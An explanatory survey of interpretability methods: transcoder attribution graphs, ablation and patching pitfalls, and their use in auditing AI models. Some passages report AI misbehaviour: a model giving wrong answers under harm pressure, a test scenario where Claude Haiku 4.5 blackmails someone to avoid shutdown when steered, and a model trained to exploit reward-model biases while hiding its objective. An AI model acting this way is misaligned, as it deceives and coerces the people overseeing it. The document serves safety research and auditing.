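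The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token. Training a transcoder like this takes a lot of compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B would take about 3,800 hours on an H100 graphics card. They note that researchers can use per-layer transcoders or even MLP neurons instead, although neurons did worse in their tests.

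### From a replacement model to a graph

Researchers build a replacement model by substituting the transcoder for the MLP layers. Its errors accumulate from layer to layer, so the researchers build a local replacement model for each prompt. At every layer and token, they add back the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's prediction. They also freeze the attention weights and the layer normalisation scaling factors at their values in the real model.

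The outputs now match the real model's exactly. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses the same method, points out that this holds only for the given input, because the error terms are specific to it.

Once attention and normalisation are frozen, everything between two features is linear. The contribution of a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

$$\text{edge}_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell} e_t \cdot \left(J_{\ell \to t}\, d_{s,\ell}\right).$$

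Here $d_{s,\ell}$ is the vector that $s$ writes at layer $\ell$, and $e_t$ is the encoder vector of $t$. The matrix $J_{\ell \to t}$ describes how the frozen attention heads and the residual stream carry that vector to the layer and token where $t$ reads.

Suppose a feature at the word "Dallas" has activation 3 and output vector $(1, 0)$, so it writes $(3, 0)$. An attention head at the last token gives "Dallas" half of its attention and copies the vector without otherwise changing it, so $(1.5, 0)$ arrives. If the target feature's input vector is $(0.8, 0.6)$, the edge between the two features has weight $1.5 \times 0.8 = 1.2$. The weights of all the edges into a feature add up to its value before the threshold. Unlike the estimates from attribution patching, these weights are exact for the local replacement model, though not necessarily for the real one.

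#### Pruning

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To find the important ones, researchers take the absolute value of each edge and divide by the total input to its target, so that every node's inputs sum to 1. If $A$ is the matrix of these shares, the influence of each node on each other node over paths of any length is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I.$$

Suppose "Austin" gets 60 per cent of its input from a Texas feature, 20 per cent directly from a Dallas feature and 20 per cent from error terms. The Texas feature gets 80 per cent of its input from the Dallas feature and 20 per cent from error terms. The Dallas feature's influence on the answer is then $0.2 + 0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.68$, and the error terms account for the remaining 0.32.

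By default, pruning keeps the nodes that account for about 80 per cent of the influence on the output. This removes roughly 90 per cent of the nodes and about 99.8 per cent of the edges. Hundreds of nodes may remain. Researchers label them using the examples that activate them most strongly and manually group features with similar roles, which takes time and requires some judgement.

An investigator with both a base model and its fine-tuned version can draw a smaller graph. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* describes how to learn features that represent what fine-tuning changed, and the graph includes only these features. They affect one another through the base model's MLP layers, which are kept fixed.

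### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) drew the graph for the Dallas prompt in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Features for Dallas contribute to features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" contribute to a group that the researchers call "say a capital", which promotes names of capitals in general. The Texas and "say a capital" groups both contribute to "say Austin". The graph also has direct edges from Dallas to Austin, so the two-step route seems to exist alongside a shortcut.

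To check this in the real model, the researchers inhibited one group of features at a time by setting its features to a negative multiple of their normal activation. They had fixed the labels and groups beforehand. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas and "say Austin" features but left the "say a capital" features largely unaffected, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened the "say a capital" features but hardly changed the Texas features. When the researchers inhibited the "say a capital" features, the model gave answers that were not capitals.

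The researchers then ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" to find features for California. Back on the Dallas prompt, they inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin can't explain this answer, because Dallas was still in the prompt. Swapping in features for a place that isn't a US state sometimes needed a stronger intervention.

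Some agreement between a graph and an intervention is uninformative. The researchers hold the MLP outputs at precomputed values up to a chosen layer, so direct effects on features before that layer have to match the graph. Effects on later features and on the answer could have differed from it, so "Sacramento" is the most convincing result here. The test is also fairly lenient, because changing the answer often takes a stronger intervention than setting features to zero, and Ameisen and colleagues typically try several layers and report the one with the largest effect.

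### How much of the model a graph covers

The Dallas prompt is one of the cases where the method worked. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even these successful graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

One reason is that the transcoder is an imperfect copy. For an 18-layer research model, the replacement model without error terms predicted the same next token as the original 50 per cent of the time. The test was fairly hard because it used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence. The normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5 per cent for that model and 21.7 per cent for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

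Errors appear in a graph as nodes with outputs but no inputs, so a path traced back to one ends there. The replacement score is the share of influence on the answer that can be traced back to the prompt. In the Dallas example, which uses invented numbers, it would be 0.68. For a real prompt that ends in "telephone", the cross-layer graph scored 0.61 and the per-layer graph 0.37. Their completeness scores, which give partial credit for explaining some of a node's inputs, were similar, at 0.80 and 0.78.

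Unusual prompts are harder to trace. When someone used scrambled letters to ask Claude to write malware, it refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal features got their input.

Researchers from five organisations have since reproduced many of the original findings on smaller models. Their joint review reports that error nodes often block the important paths. Fine-tuning a transcoder to match the model's final output didn't help with this. On GPT-2, it reduced the KL divergence from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score fell from 0.723 to 0.705.

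A graph also covers only one prompt, so it can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not how it adds numbers in general. Ameisen and colleagues found features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that act like entries in an addition table, such as one for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. Other researchers have evidence that models place numbers along a helix and add them using something like trigonometry. The review suggests that transcoders can "shatter" such a structure into many separate features, each correct for its own inputs.

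### The right output from a different mechanism

A transcoder can also predict a layer's output perfectly and still compute it differently, a problem called mechanistic unfaithfulness. The first clear demonstration is a preliminary note by Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*. The model to be imitated takes the absolute value of each number in a list, using two neurons per number:

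$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

On random inputs, a transcoder easily learns this solution. Olah then made one input, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$, appear in 5 per cent of the training data. The transcoder learned a feature specifically for $p$, of the form

$$p \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b),$$

and changed the features for the first three numbers so that they were no longer active on $p$. The original model treats $p$ like any other input. The transcoder memorised it because the sparsity penalty favours one active feature over three.

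With $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$, the new feature alone gives the correct first three outputs on $p$, $(1, 1, 1)$. But if the first input falls to 0.9, the feature's value becomes $2.9 - 2 = 0.9$, and the outputs are $(0.9, 0.9, 0.9)$ instead of the correct $(0.9, 1, 1)$. An investigator looking only at $p$ would conclude that the model detects a familiar pattern, when it is handling three numbers independently.

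Small changes to the input reveal the difference, so Olah added a penalty for any mismatch between the transcoder's derivatives and the model's. This removed the memorised feature, although some other features remained slightly off. Olah doesn't recommend matching the derivatives exactly in real models, because superposition probably adds small derivatives that aren't worth imitating.

#### Skipped steps

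Cross-layer transcoders can also reproduce a network's outputs without reproducing the steps that led to them. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, presented at ICML in 2026, tests them on a hand-built network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). The network's first layer computes whether a differs from b and whether c differs from d, and its second layer computes whether both are true. The cross-layer transcoder reproduced every output without activating any second-layer features. Instead, its first-layer features responded to whole combinations of the four inputs and wrote the final answer directly.

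The sparsity penalty encourages this too. If a feature's output vector has length 1, adding a second vector of length 1 for a later layer raises the total length only to $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, while using another feature for that layer would raise the sum of the lengths to 2. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the contributions in cross-layer graphs came from the first two layers, whereas those in per-layer graphs were spread evenly. This evidence is only indirect because nobody knows the true circuits in Gemma.

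If the bias also affects Claude, it would make two steps look like one. That is a stronger reason to doubt the direct edges from Dallas to Austin than to doubt the path through Texas.

Ameisen and colleagues measured how well the graphs predict the real model's behaviour. On 20 prompts, they ablated each feature in the graph and recorded the change in later features. The rank correlation between predicted influence and actual effect was 0.72. They also made the same change in the real model and the local replacement model. One layer later, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over further layers, so short paths through a graph are more reliable than long ones.

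### What frozen attention hides

Freezing attention makes the calculation linear, but the graph then shows only what information the attention heads moved, not why they attended where they did. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally", which is obvious, but doesn't explain why the heads attended to that word. On a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to option B without explaining how the model picked it.

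Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill in part of this gap. A head's attention score depends on two residual streams: one at the token that is attending (the query) and one at the token it might attend to (the key). If SAE features $i$ and $j$ are active there with strengths $f_i$ and $g_j$, the score is

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i,j} f_i\, g_j \left(d_i^T W_{QK}\, d_j\right) + \text{bias and error terms},$$

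where $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices. Each pair of features therefore raises or lowers the score by a definite amount.

For the question about the war, the important pair was a "need a multiple-choice answer" feature at the end of the prompt and a "correct answer" feature at option B. Weakening the "correct answer" features on B and strengthening them on another option changed the model's choice. For "Aunt Sally", removing a feature for names of aunts and uncles from the key side of the relevant attention heads made the model suggest generic aunt names.

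The method uses SAEs at every layer instead of transcoders, so contributions through the MLP layers are no longer linear. It also doesn't automatically show why an attention head ignored the other tokens. A more recent alternative from the group OpenMOSS replaces both the MLP and attention layers with sparse units, and Neuronpedia now draws graphs made this way for Qwen3-1.7B.

### Why stated harm leads to wrong answers

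Attention was decisive in a study of a model withholding information. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Harm Pressure in Multiple-Choice Question Settings*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 questions with two options each, and it got all of them right. When they began each question with a sentence suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent. The model may have been guessing, which would give about that accuracy, or it may have deliberately answered half of the questions wrongly.

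The researchers first checked whether the harmful context changes which answer the model represents as true. They compared the activation of the "correct answer" feature on the two options. The activation was weaker overall with the harmful sentence than without it. It was still stronger on the right option in about 93 per cent of cases, so the model mostly still represented the right answer as true while giving the wrong one.

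Another possibility was that the attention heads still selected the right option and a later layer reversed the choice. The heads would then have attended more to the right option, but they often didn't, so the problem had to arise in the attention scores or earlier.

The researchers therefore looked at which pairs of features determined those scores. The pair that normally favours the right answer was still present, but a second pair counteracted it. This second pair consisted of a query feature they called "refuse-and-redirect", which is active when the model detects harm and offers an alternative, and a group of "harm detection" features at the key. In a typical answer-selecting head, the pair's interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average of 1,000 random pairs. The interaction between "refuse-and-redirect" and "correct answer" was negligible.

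A made-up example shows how this could change the answer. Suppose a head scores the right option 2 and the wrong one 0, so the right option gets 88 per cent of the attention split between them. If the harm features lower the right option's score by 2.5 and the wrong option's by only 0.2, the scores become −0.5 and −0.2, and the right option's share falls to 43 per cent. The head now copies the wrong letter, even though the "correct answer" feature is as active as before.

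Steering against the "refuse-and-redirect" feature restored accuracy to 93 per cent. Steering against it only in the queries of some middle-layer attention heads gave the same result, which is good evidence that the feature acts through attention.

The evidence for the harm features is less clear. When the researchers suppressed the "harm detection" feature on the right option, the model did not consistently return to the right answer. Strengthening the feature on the wrong option, so that this option seemed more harmful, raised accuracy to 81 per cent, but the researchers had to steer at more layers and earlier ones. Suppressing one feature may not be enough because several may represent harm together. Parts of the activations that the dictionary failed to reconstruct also interacted with "refuse-and-redirect", and the researchers don't yet know what those parts contain.

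The base model answered all 129 questions correctly even with the harmful sentences. Later training must therefore have led to the behaviour, but it could have built the mechanism or extended an existing one to new situations. The same refusal feature reduces attention to lists of medical symptoms, where the model typically declines to diagnose and recommends a doctor.

### Two features for "green"

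The harm study depended on picking the right refusal feature. Often several features respond most strongly to similar text and promote similar words, but only one affects the answer. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*, describe two such features active when a Claude model answers "What is the color of grass?" Both fire on the word "green" in computer code and promote words for green. Inhibiting one changes the answer to "Red", but inhibiting the other has no effect.

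They differ in the later features they connect to. The one that matters feeds features for naming colours, including one that promotes the word "green". The other feeds features for writing hex codes, the six-character codes for colours in web pages. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green, inhibiting this second feature changed the answer from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue).

To rank connections, they start with the virtual weight $V_{ij}$, the dot product of what feature $i$ writes and what feature $j$ reads. This can be large for two features that are never active on the same text, in which case it has no effect. They therefore multiply it by how active $i$ tends to be when $j$ is active:

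$$V_{ij}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i\, a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\, V_{ij}.$$

The name stands for target-weighted expected residual attribution. A virtual weight of 5 between features that never fire together becomes 0.

The researchers collected ten groups of three to five lookalike features. In each group, one feature could change the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked each group's features from most to least likely to change the answer. If the right feature is ranked $r$ out of $n$, its normalised rank is $(r-1)/(n-1)$, so 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5.

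| Information about each feature | Normalised rank |
|---|---|
| Top examples | 0.457 |
| Top examples and promoted words | 0.446 |
| Top examples and downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

With the usual descriptions alone, Opus did little better than guessing. Adding the downstream features helped more than adding the promoted words, but the sample was small, at ten groups, and even the best result was far from perfect.

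The researchers also used the method on several features related to desperation. In a test scenario, Claude Haiku 4.5 can avoid being shut down by blackmailing someone, but it normally refuses. Only one of these features had connections that suggested acting on desperation rather than only describing it, and steering with that feature was the only intervention that led to blackmail.

This ranking can miss inhibition. If one feature reliably keeps another from firing, the two are never active together, so their connection scores zero however strong it is.

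## Testing whether the located part is responsible

The two features for "green" looked alike until researchers inhibited them. Researchers need to test any part that a search finds by intervening on it in the same way. Interventions can mislead too, by making a part that the model relies on look idle or one that it never uses look responsible. Researchers therefore need several checks, each of which catches a different error.

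### What to put in the part's place

To test whether a part is necessary, researchers replace its activation with a value that carries no information about the current prompt. They can use zero, the average over a dataset, or the value from another prompt chosen at random (resampled ablation).

Suppose a neuron's activation is 11 on half of all prompts and 9 on the rest. Setting it to zero removes this distinction, but also gives later layers a value far below the usual 9 or 11. Setting it to the mean, 10, removes the distinction while keeping the value close to normal. Resampling, which replaces the activation with one from another prompt, sometimes puts 11 where the neuron should have 9, so later layers receive false information about the prompt.

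Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the loss of information "deletion" and the insertion of false or contradictory information "spoofing". Only deletion shows how much the model needs the part. To keep spoofing low, they use the constant that does the least damage:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathcal{L}\bigl(M_a(x),\, M(x)\bigr),$$

where $M(x)$ is the model's normal output, $M_a(x)$ is its output with the part fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart they are. This constant carries no information about the prompt either, so any extra damage from the other methods must be spoofing.

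Researchers ran this test on the attention heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small, using the indirect-object task. They also ran a more careful ablation, which replaces a component's activation with its activation on the same sentence with different names, and checked which methods ranked the components similarly.

| Ablation | Damage from the best constant, as a share of this method's damage | Rank correlation with the name-swap ablation |
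|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resampled | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Best constant | 100% | 0.907 |

Setting a component's output to zero (zero ablation) removes the information it carries, but can also disrupt later parts of the model by passing them a misleading value, which is called spoofing. For a typical component, spoofing caused nearly nine-tenths of the damage from zero ablation. Replacing the output with its average (mean ablation) is a reasonable default when optimising a replacement constant for every component would take too long.

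### Activations the model never produces

Changing only part of an activation can create a combination that no prompt would produce. Suppose the normal activations fill a circle of radius 1 centred on the origin, with $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ on its edge. Replacing the second coordinate of $(1, 0)$ with that of $(0, 1)$ gives $(1, 1)$, which is about 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the circle.

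In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) proved that this eventually happens with most shapes if researchers patch enough pairs. They also measured such shifts in real models for three common methods: patching along the difference between two averages, substituting an SAE's reconstruction, and distributed alignment search (DAS). DAS uses gradient descent to find a direction or subspace that changes the output in the intended way when patched.

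A shift is harmless if no later part of the model responds to it. For example, adding $v$ to the input of a matrix $W$ doesn't change the output when $Wv = 0$. But a shift can switch on a mechanism that normal prompts never use. The answer may then change as predicted for the wrong reason, or the model may misbehave in a way that nobody is measuring. Large interventions are especially suspect, and Grant and colleagues note that some published experiments multiply feature values by as much as 15.

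An investigator can check whether an intervention has produced abnormal activations by comparing the altered activations with normal ones, using the distance between two batches of normal activations as the baseline. Grant and colleagues added a penalty for abnormal activations when training distributed alignment search (DAS) on a 7-billion-parameter model. The penalty brought the altered activations closer to normal without lowering accuracy on the intended behaviour.

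### Self-repair

Researchers may ablate a part that the model relies on and see almost no change, because later components make up for the loss. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found this in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on 1,209 factual prompts. They measured how much each layer directly added to the logit of the model's top answer, and how far that logit fell when they resampled the layer's output.

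For most prompts and layers, ablating a layer lowered the top answer's logit by less than the layer's direct contribution, although one would expect at least as large a drop because ablation can also disrupt later layers. Ablating the attention in layer 18, for example, made the attention in layer 20 contribute more. Late MLP layers, which often lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two changes restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit.

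In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) studied single attention heads in several families of models on ordinary text. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, then self-repair accounts for the other 0.3. They found that repair was incomplete on average and varied enormously between tokens, and that ablating a head sometimes improved the prediction.

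Possibly 30 per cent of the repair happens without another component taking over. Removing a head's output usually reduces the norm of the residual stream, so the final normalisation scales up everything that remains.

#### Finding the backups

Ablating the three name mover heads of GPT-2 small barely affects the indirect-object task, because backup heads take over. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) reports that ablating the name movers together with the eight known backups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

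Ablating heads one at a time in the intact model therefore underrates both groups. Gong and colleagues instead rank heads by how much each one's ablation effect increases when the name movers are removed. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this ranking scored 0.941 at picking out the eight known backups. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.665.

#### Does anything switch on?

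Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that compensating "backup" components are active all along, not only after a failure. They studied four chat models that judge statements true or false, and located one or two neurons in each that carry about half of the judgement. They then varied such a neuron's signal by a dose $\lambda$ instead of deleting the neuron. At $\lambda = 1$ the neuron has its normal value, at $-1$ it has its value on a matching statement of the opposite kind, and at 0 it is halfway between.

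They then measured how much each later component contributed to the right answer. Within this range, the contribution was close to a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda.$$

Suppose a component has $\text{own} = 1$ and $\gamma = -3$. In the intact model it contributes $-2$, which counts against the right answer. At $\lambda = 0$ it contributes $+1$. Someone who saw only these two points might think the component had changed its behaviour to compensate, although it followed the same rule throughout. Of the 81 later components tested, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the results at intermediate doses fairly well.

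Another reason to distrust zero ablation is that it can push a neuron far beyond its value on a false statement. If a neuron's value is 5 on a true statement and 3 on the matching false one, the midpoint is 4. Measured from that midpoint, the true statement is a dose of $+1$ and the false one a dose of $-1$. Setting the neuron to zero is a dose of $-4$, four times as far from the midpoint as the false statement.

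The evidence comes mostly from one task, and the researchers chose components whose output vectors favour or suppress words about truth. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the rule. The rule may not cover every backup, but a small ablation effect is still poor evidence that the model doesn't use a part.

### When a direction does more than the whole activation

Patching can also make an unused part look sufficient. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains this using disconnected directions, whose values differ between the prompts but don't affect the output, and dormant directions, which could change the output but have the same value on both prompts.

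Suppose a two-dimensional activation has a disconnected first coordinate, which doesn't affect the output, and a dormant second coordinate, which can affect the output but stays at 0 on both prompts. The activation is $(1, 0)$ on prompt A and $(-1, 0)$ on prompt B. Copying the whole activation from A to B doesn't change the output, because only the disconnected coordinate changes.

Now patch only along the diagonal $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt2$. The two activations differ by $\sqrt2$ along $v$, so the result is

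$$(-1, 0) + \sqrt2\, v = (-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1).$$

The second coordinate is now 1, a value it has on neither prompt, and the output changes. The patch changed this dormant coordinate because the prompts differ in the disconnected one. An investigator who had found $v$ by searching for a direction that changes the output would conclude that $v$ carries the information.

Makelov and colleagues found a case like this in GPT-2 small. They used DAS to look for a direction that carries the order of the two names in the indirect-object task, searching separately in the hidden neurons of an MLP layer and in the residual stream. They then removed the part of each direction that the next matrix maps to zero. The scores are the percentage fall in the logit difference. A score above 100 per cent means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

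| Location | Whole activation | Learned direction | Direction without its disconnected part |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP layer | −8% | 46.7% | 13.5% |
| Residual stream | 123.6% | 140.7% | 127.5% |

Most of the MLP-layer direction's effect depended on a part of the direction that can't affect anything by itself, whereas the residual-stream direction's effect hardly depended on such a part. The same mechanism may explain why ROME can change a fact at layers where causal tracing finds little effect, because a rank-one edit can also work through a pathway that is normally inactive.

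#### The reply from the developers of DAS

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) argues that the test can reject good directions. It uses a toy network from the original study, which turns an input $x$ into three hidden values $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs twice the second plus the third. The second value is always 0, so the third carries the signal. Patching the third value from a run with $x = 5$ into a run with $x = 1$ changes the output from 1 to 5. With the disconnected part of that direction removed, the same patch gives only 1.8, so the test would wrongly classify the direction as an illusion.

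They also thought the GPT-2 evidence was weak, because the MLP direction changed the model's preferred name in only 4.2 per cent of cases, which they read as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that a circuit often has several components that contribute to the same signal, so one that shifts the logits by half matters even if it rarely changes the answer.

The objection to the test seems right, but it does not address the most informative result in the table, which is that patching the whole MLP layer did not push the model towards the wrong name at all. Investigators should therefore always run the whole-activation patch as a control.

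#### Why learned directions overshoot

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) generalised this control in *Whose Effect Is It?*. They proved that if an activation is split into parts at right angles to each other, the effects of the parts add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of the whole. If the whole activation shifts the log odds by 2 and a learned direction shifts them by 5, the remainder must shift them by about −3. The direction has a larger effect because it leaves out the part that pushes the other way, which doesn't make it a purer representation of the concept.

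The usual way of training distributed alignment search (DAS) favours directions with exaggerated effects, because its loss keeps falling as the effect grows. On film reviews in a small Qwen model, patching one learned direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire prompt. Training DAS to match the effect of replacing the entire prompt removed most of the excess. The result was the same across fourteen models.

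A misleading direction can still pass the control. In the three-value network, patching along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt2$ also gives exactly 5, the same as patching everything, even though it works through the two values that normally do nothing.

### Keeping only the circuit

The indirect-object circuit kept 87 per cent of the logit difference when researchers ablated everything else. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the test with other reasonable settings. They ablated connections instead of whole heads, resampled activations instead of using averages, and ablated at every token position instead of only those outside the circuit. Some combinations gave scores above 100 per cent and others below zero.

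The percentage of the full model's logit difference that a circuit recovers depends on whether researchers average across prompts before or after dividing. Suppose the circuit's logit difference is 2 on each of two prompts, while the full model's is 4 on one and 0.1 on the other. Dividing the averages gives 98 per cent, while averaging the two percentages, 50 and 2,000, gives 1,025 per cent. Neither figure shows that the circuit fits both prompts badly, so researchers should report the spread across prompts too.

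### Specificity

If steering a model in almost any direction produces the behaviour, then producing it by steering along a candidate direction doesn't show that the direction is responsible. In a November 2026 experiment on 16 backdoored models, steering along a probe's direction worked no better than steering along random ones. A probe can find a direction that correlates with the backdoor but that the model doesn't use.

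Researchers can test a candidate direction by comparing its effect with the effects of random directions of the same length, at the same layer and token positions. If the candidate were no different from a random direction, it would have a 1 in 20 chance of having a larger effect than all of 19 random directions. This holds only if researchers chose the candidate before the test. If they picked it as the strongest of 1,000, they should compare it with the strongest of 1,000 random directions.

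Random controls can be too easy to beat, so Gong and colleagues set a harder test for their backup heads. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth and in how much removing them hurt task performance and changed the output. Removing these sets identified the backup heads with an average score of 0.40, compared with about 0.94 for removing the name movers. The backup heads therefore respond to the loss of the name movers in particular rather than to damage in general.

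Researchers also need to test learned directions on prompts they didn't use to find them. In one experiment on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues point out that this training may only find a direction that produces one answer. If the direction represents something general, such as the location of a landmark, it should also work for landmarks outside the training set.

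Scores based on logits may not show whether the model's behaviour has changed. If an intervention lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 and raises that of the wrong name from 0.495 to 0.4975, the logit difference halves, but the model still chooses the same name. Researchers should therefore have the model write full answers during the intervention, on both the target prompts and unrelated ones. These answers can show, for example, that a backdoored model has stopped switching to French but now writes nonsense, which means the intervention has damaged more than the backdoor.

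### More than one explanation can pass

More than one part of a network can pass all these checks. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) tests for this in networks trained on logical functions such as XOR, and small enough that every candidate explanation can be tried. It finds that several circuits can reproduce the same network's behaviour, and that a single circuit can have several interpretations.

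XOR, for example, can be computed as "a or b, but not both", or as "a without b, or b without a". If a network's neurons fit both descriptions, tests of its outputs can't distinguish between them.

The right circuit can depend on the test, even when researchers know the program the model runs. Miller and colleagues examined a tiny transformer compiled from a program that calculates what share of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only the position of each token. Positions are the same in every prompt, so replacing the connection's value with its value from another prompt (resampling) changes nothing, and the connection seems unnecessary. Setting the value to zero (zero ablation) removes the position information, and the connection seems essential. The connection belongs in the circuit only if working out the position counts as part of the task.

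One reply is that a description doesn't always have to be unique. Wu and colleagues regard multiple descriptions as normal, since a network that computes $x - x + x$ copies its input in two ways. An investigator who wants to remove a behaviour may need only one description that predicts what an edit will do. A claim to have found the only mechanism behind the behaviour needs more evidence, because a second mechanism could keep the behaviour going.

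#### Maps flexible enough to fit anything

Researchers use causal abstraction to test whether a model follows a particular algorithm. They write down the algorithm's variables, such as which name came first, and learn a map between those variables and the model's activations. Then they change a variable in the algorithm and make the matching change in the model. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which the algorithm and the model then give the same answer.

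Sutter and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, argue that a perfect score is little evidence that a network uses the algorithm if the map can be arbitrarily complicated. Suppose every prompt produces a different activation. A flexible map can identify the prompt from its activation and compute the algorithm's variables for that prompt. When researchers change a variable, the inverse map only has to produce an activation that leads the later layers to the required answer. Because the map itself runs the algorithm, the score can be perfect even if the network can't do the task. Sutter and colleagues reached 100 per cent on the indirect-object task with randomly initialised language models.

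The natural defence is to allow only linear maps, as standard DAS does. This rules out the construction above but doesn't solve the whole problem. Tanyel and Ayvaz cite Sutter and colleagues' finding that even a linear map sometimes scores higher than the network's own accuracy, perhaps because the map has learned the task too. A map that has learned the task would also score well on new prompts, so a better control is to fit the same kind of map to an untrained network.

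### What the benchmarks reward

Mueller and colleagues' Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (2025) compares methods for finding circuits and for finding the variables of an algorithm. The best circuit-finding methods used attribution or learned which connections to keep. Distributed alignment search (DAS) was best at finding variables, while sparse autoencoder (SAE) features were no better than the plain coordinates of the activations.

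The DAS result may not show that DAS locates the responsible part better, because benchmarks of this kind score a method by how strongly or how often its intervention produces the intended output. On an older benchmark, CausalGym, the median DAS score was two to three times that of patching the whole activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz re-examined those results and concluded that DAS led because it overshot, rather than because it found a better place in the network.

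Circuit benchmarks have a similar weakness if their reference circuits are based on a different ablation from the one the methods use. On two compiled transformers, three automatic methods failed to recover the circuits that earlier researchers considered correct. Those circuits were based on zero ablation, while the methods used resampling. When Miller and colleagues compared the results with the circuits that resampling requires, and had all three methods score individual connections, each method recovered the circuits perfectly.

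## What these methods have found in audits of AI models

Someone auditing a model before release has no list of known flaws to check their findings against, and the model may have no flaws. Examining the model's internals is worth the effort only if it reveals something that questioning the model or searching its training data would miss.

### The 2025 auditing game

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave a model a hidden objective and challenged other researchers to find it. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, four teams took part, and three of them received the model's weights and samples of its training data.

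*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model, a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, acquired its objective. It first trained on synthetic documents about an invented Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases that all reward models, which score a model's answers during training, supposedly share. These included a preference for recipes that contain chocolate and an aversion to advising people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases while concealing why. To win, an auditor has to discover that the model is exploiting what it knows about reward models, not just that it favours chocolate in recipes.

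Some interpretability tools did let auditors win, but Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that they worked by helping the auditor trace the odd behaviour back to the training data. In earlier experiments, AI auditors could succeed with an SAE trained on the same text as the model, but failed when the SAE's training text left out the documents about the Oxford study, so the SAE may have been little more than a complicated way to search for those documents.

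In later runs, AI auditors given only the pretraining text often searched it for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately. Auditors who also had the fine-tuning data did worse, apparently because they expected the problem to come from fine-tuning and mostly searched there. The game shows that auditors can find a hidden objective, but it is weak evidence that they need access to the model's internals to do so.

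### Automated auditors

Human teams can't repeat the same auditing game many times, because they soon learn the answer. Audits also take a lot of researchers' time. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes AI agents that do some of the work. One holds hundreds of probing conversations with a model in parallel, and uncovered 7 of 10 behaviours that researchers had implanted in test models. Another writes new evaluations, 88 per cent of which measure what they are supposed to.

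*AuditBench* (2026) compares auditing tools on 56 models with implanted behaviours, some of them trained not to confess. An investigator agent receives different sets of tools, and its success rate shows how useful each set is. Tools that examined the model's internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that used only the model's outputs. The most effective had other models generate varied prompts for the model under investigation. Several tools did well when tested alone but didn't help the agent, which has to decide when to use a tool and how to interpret the result.

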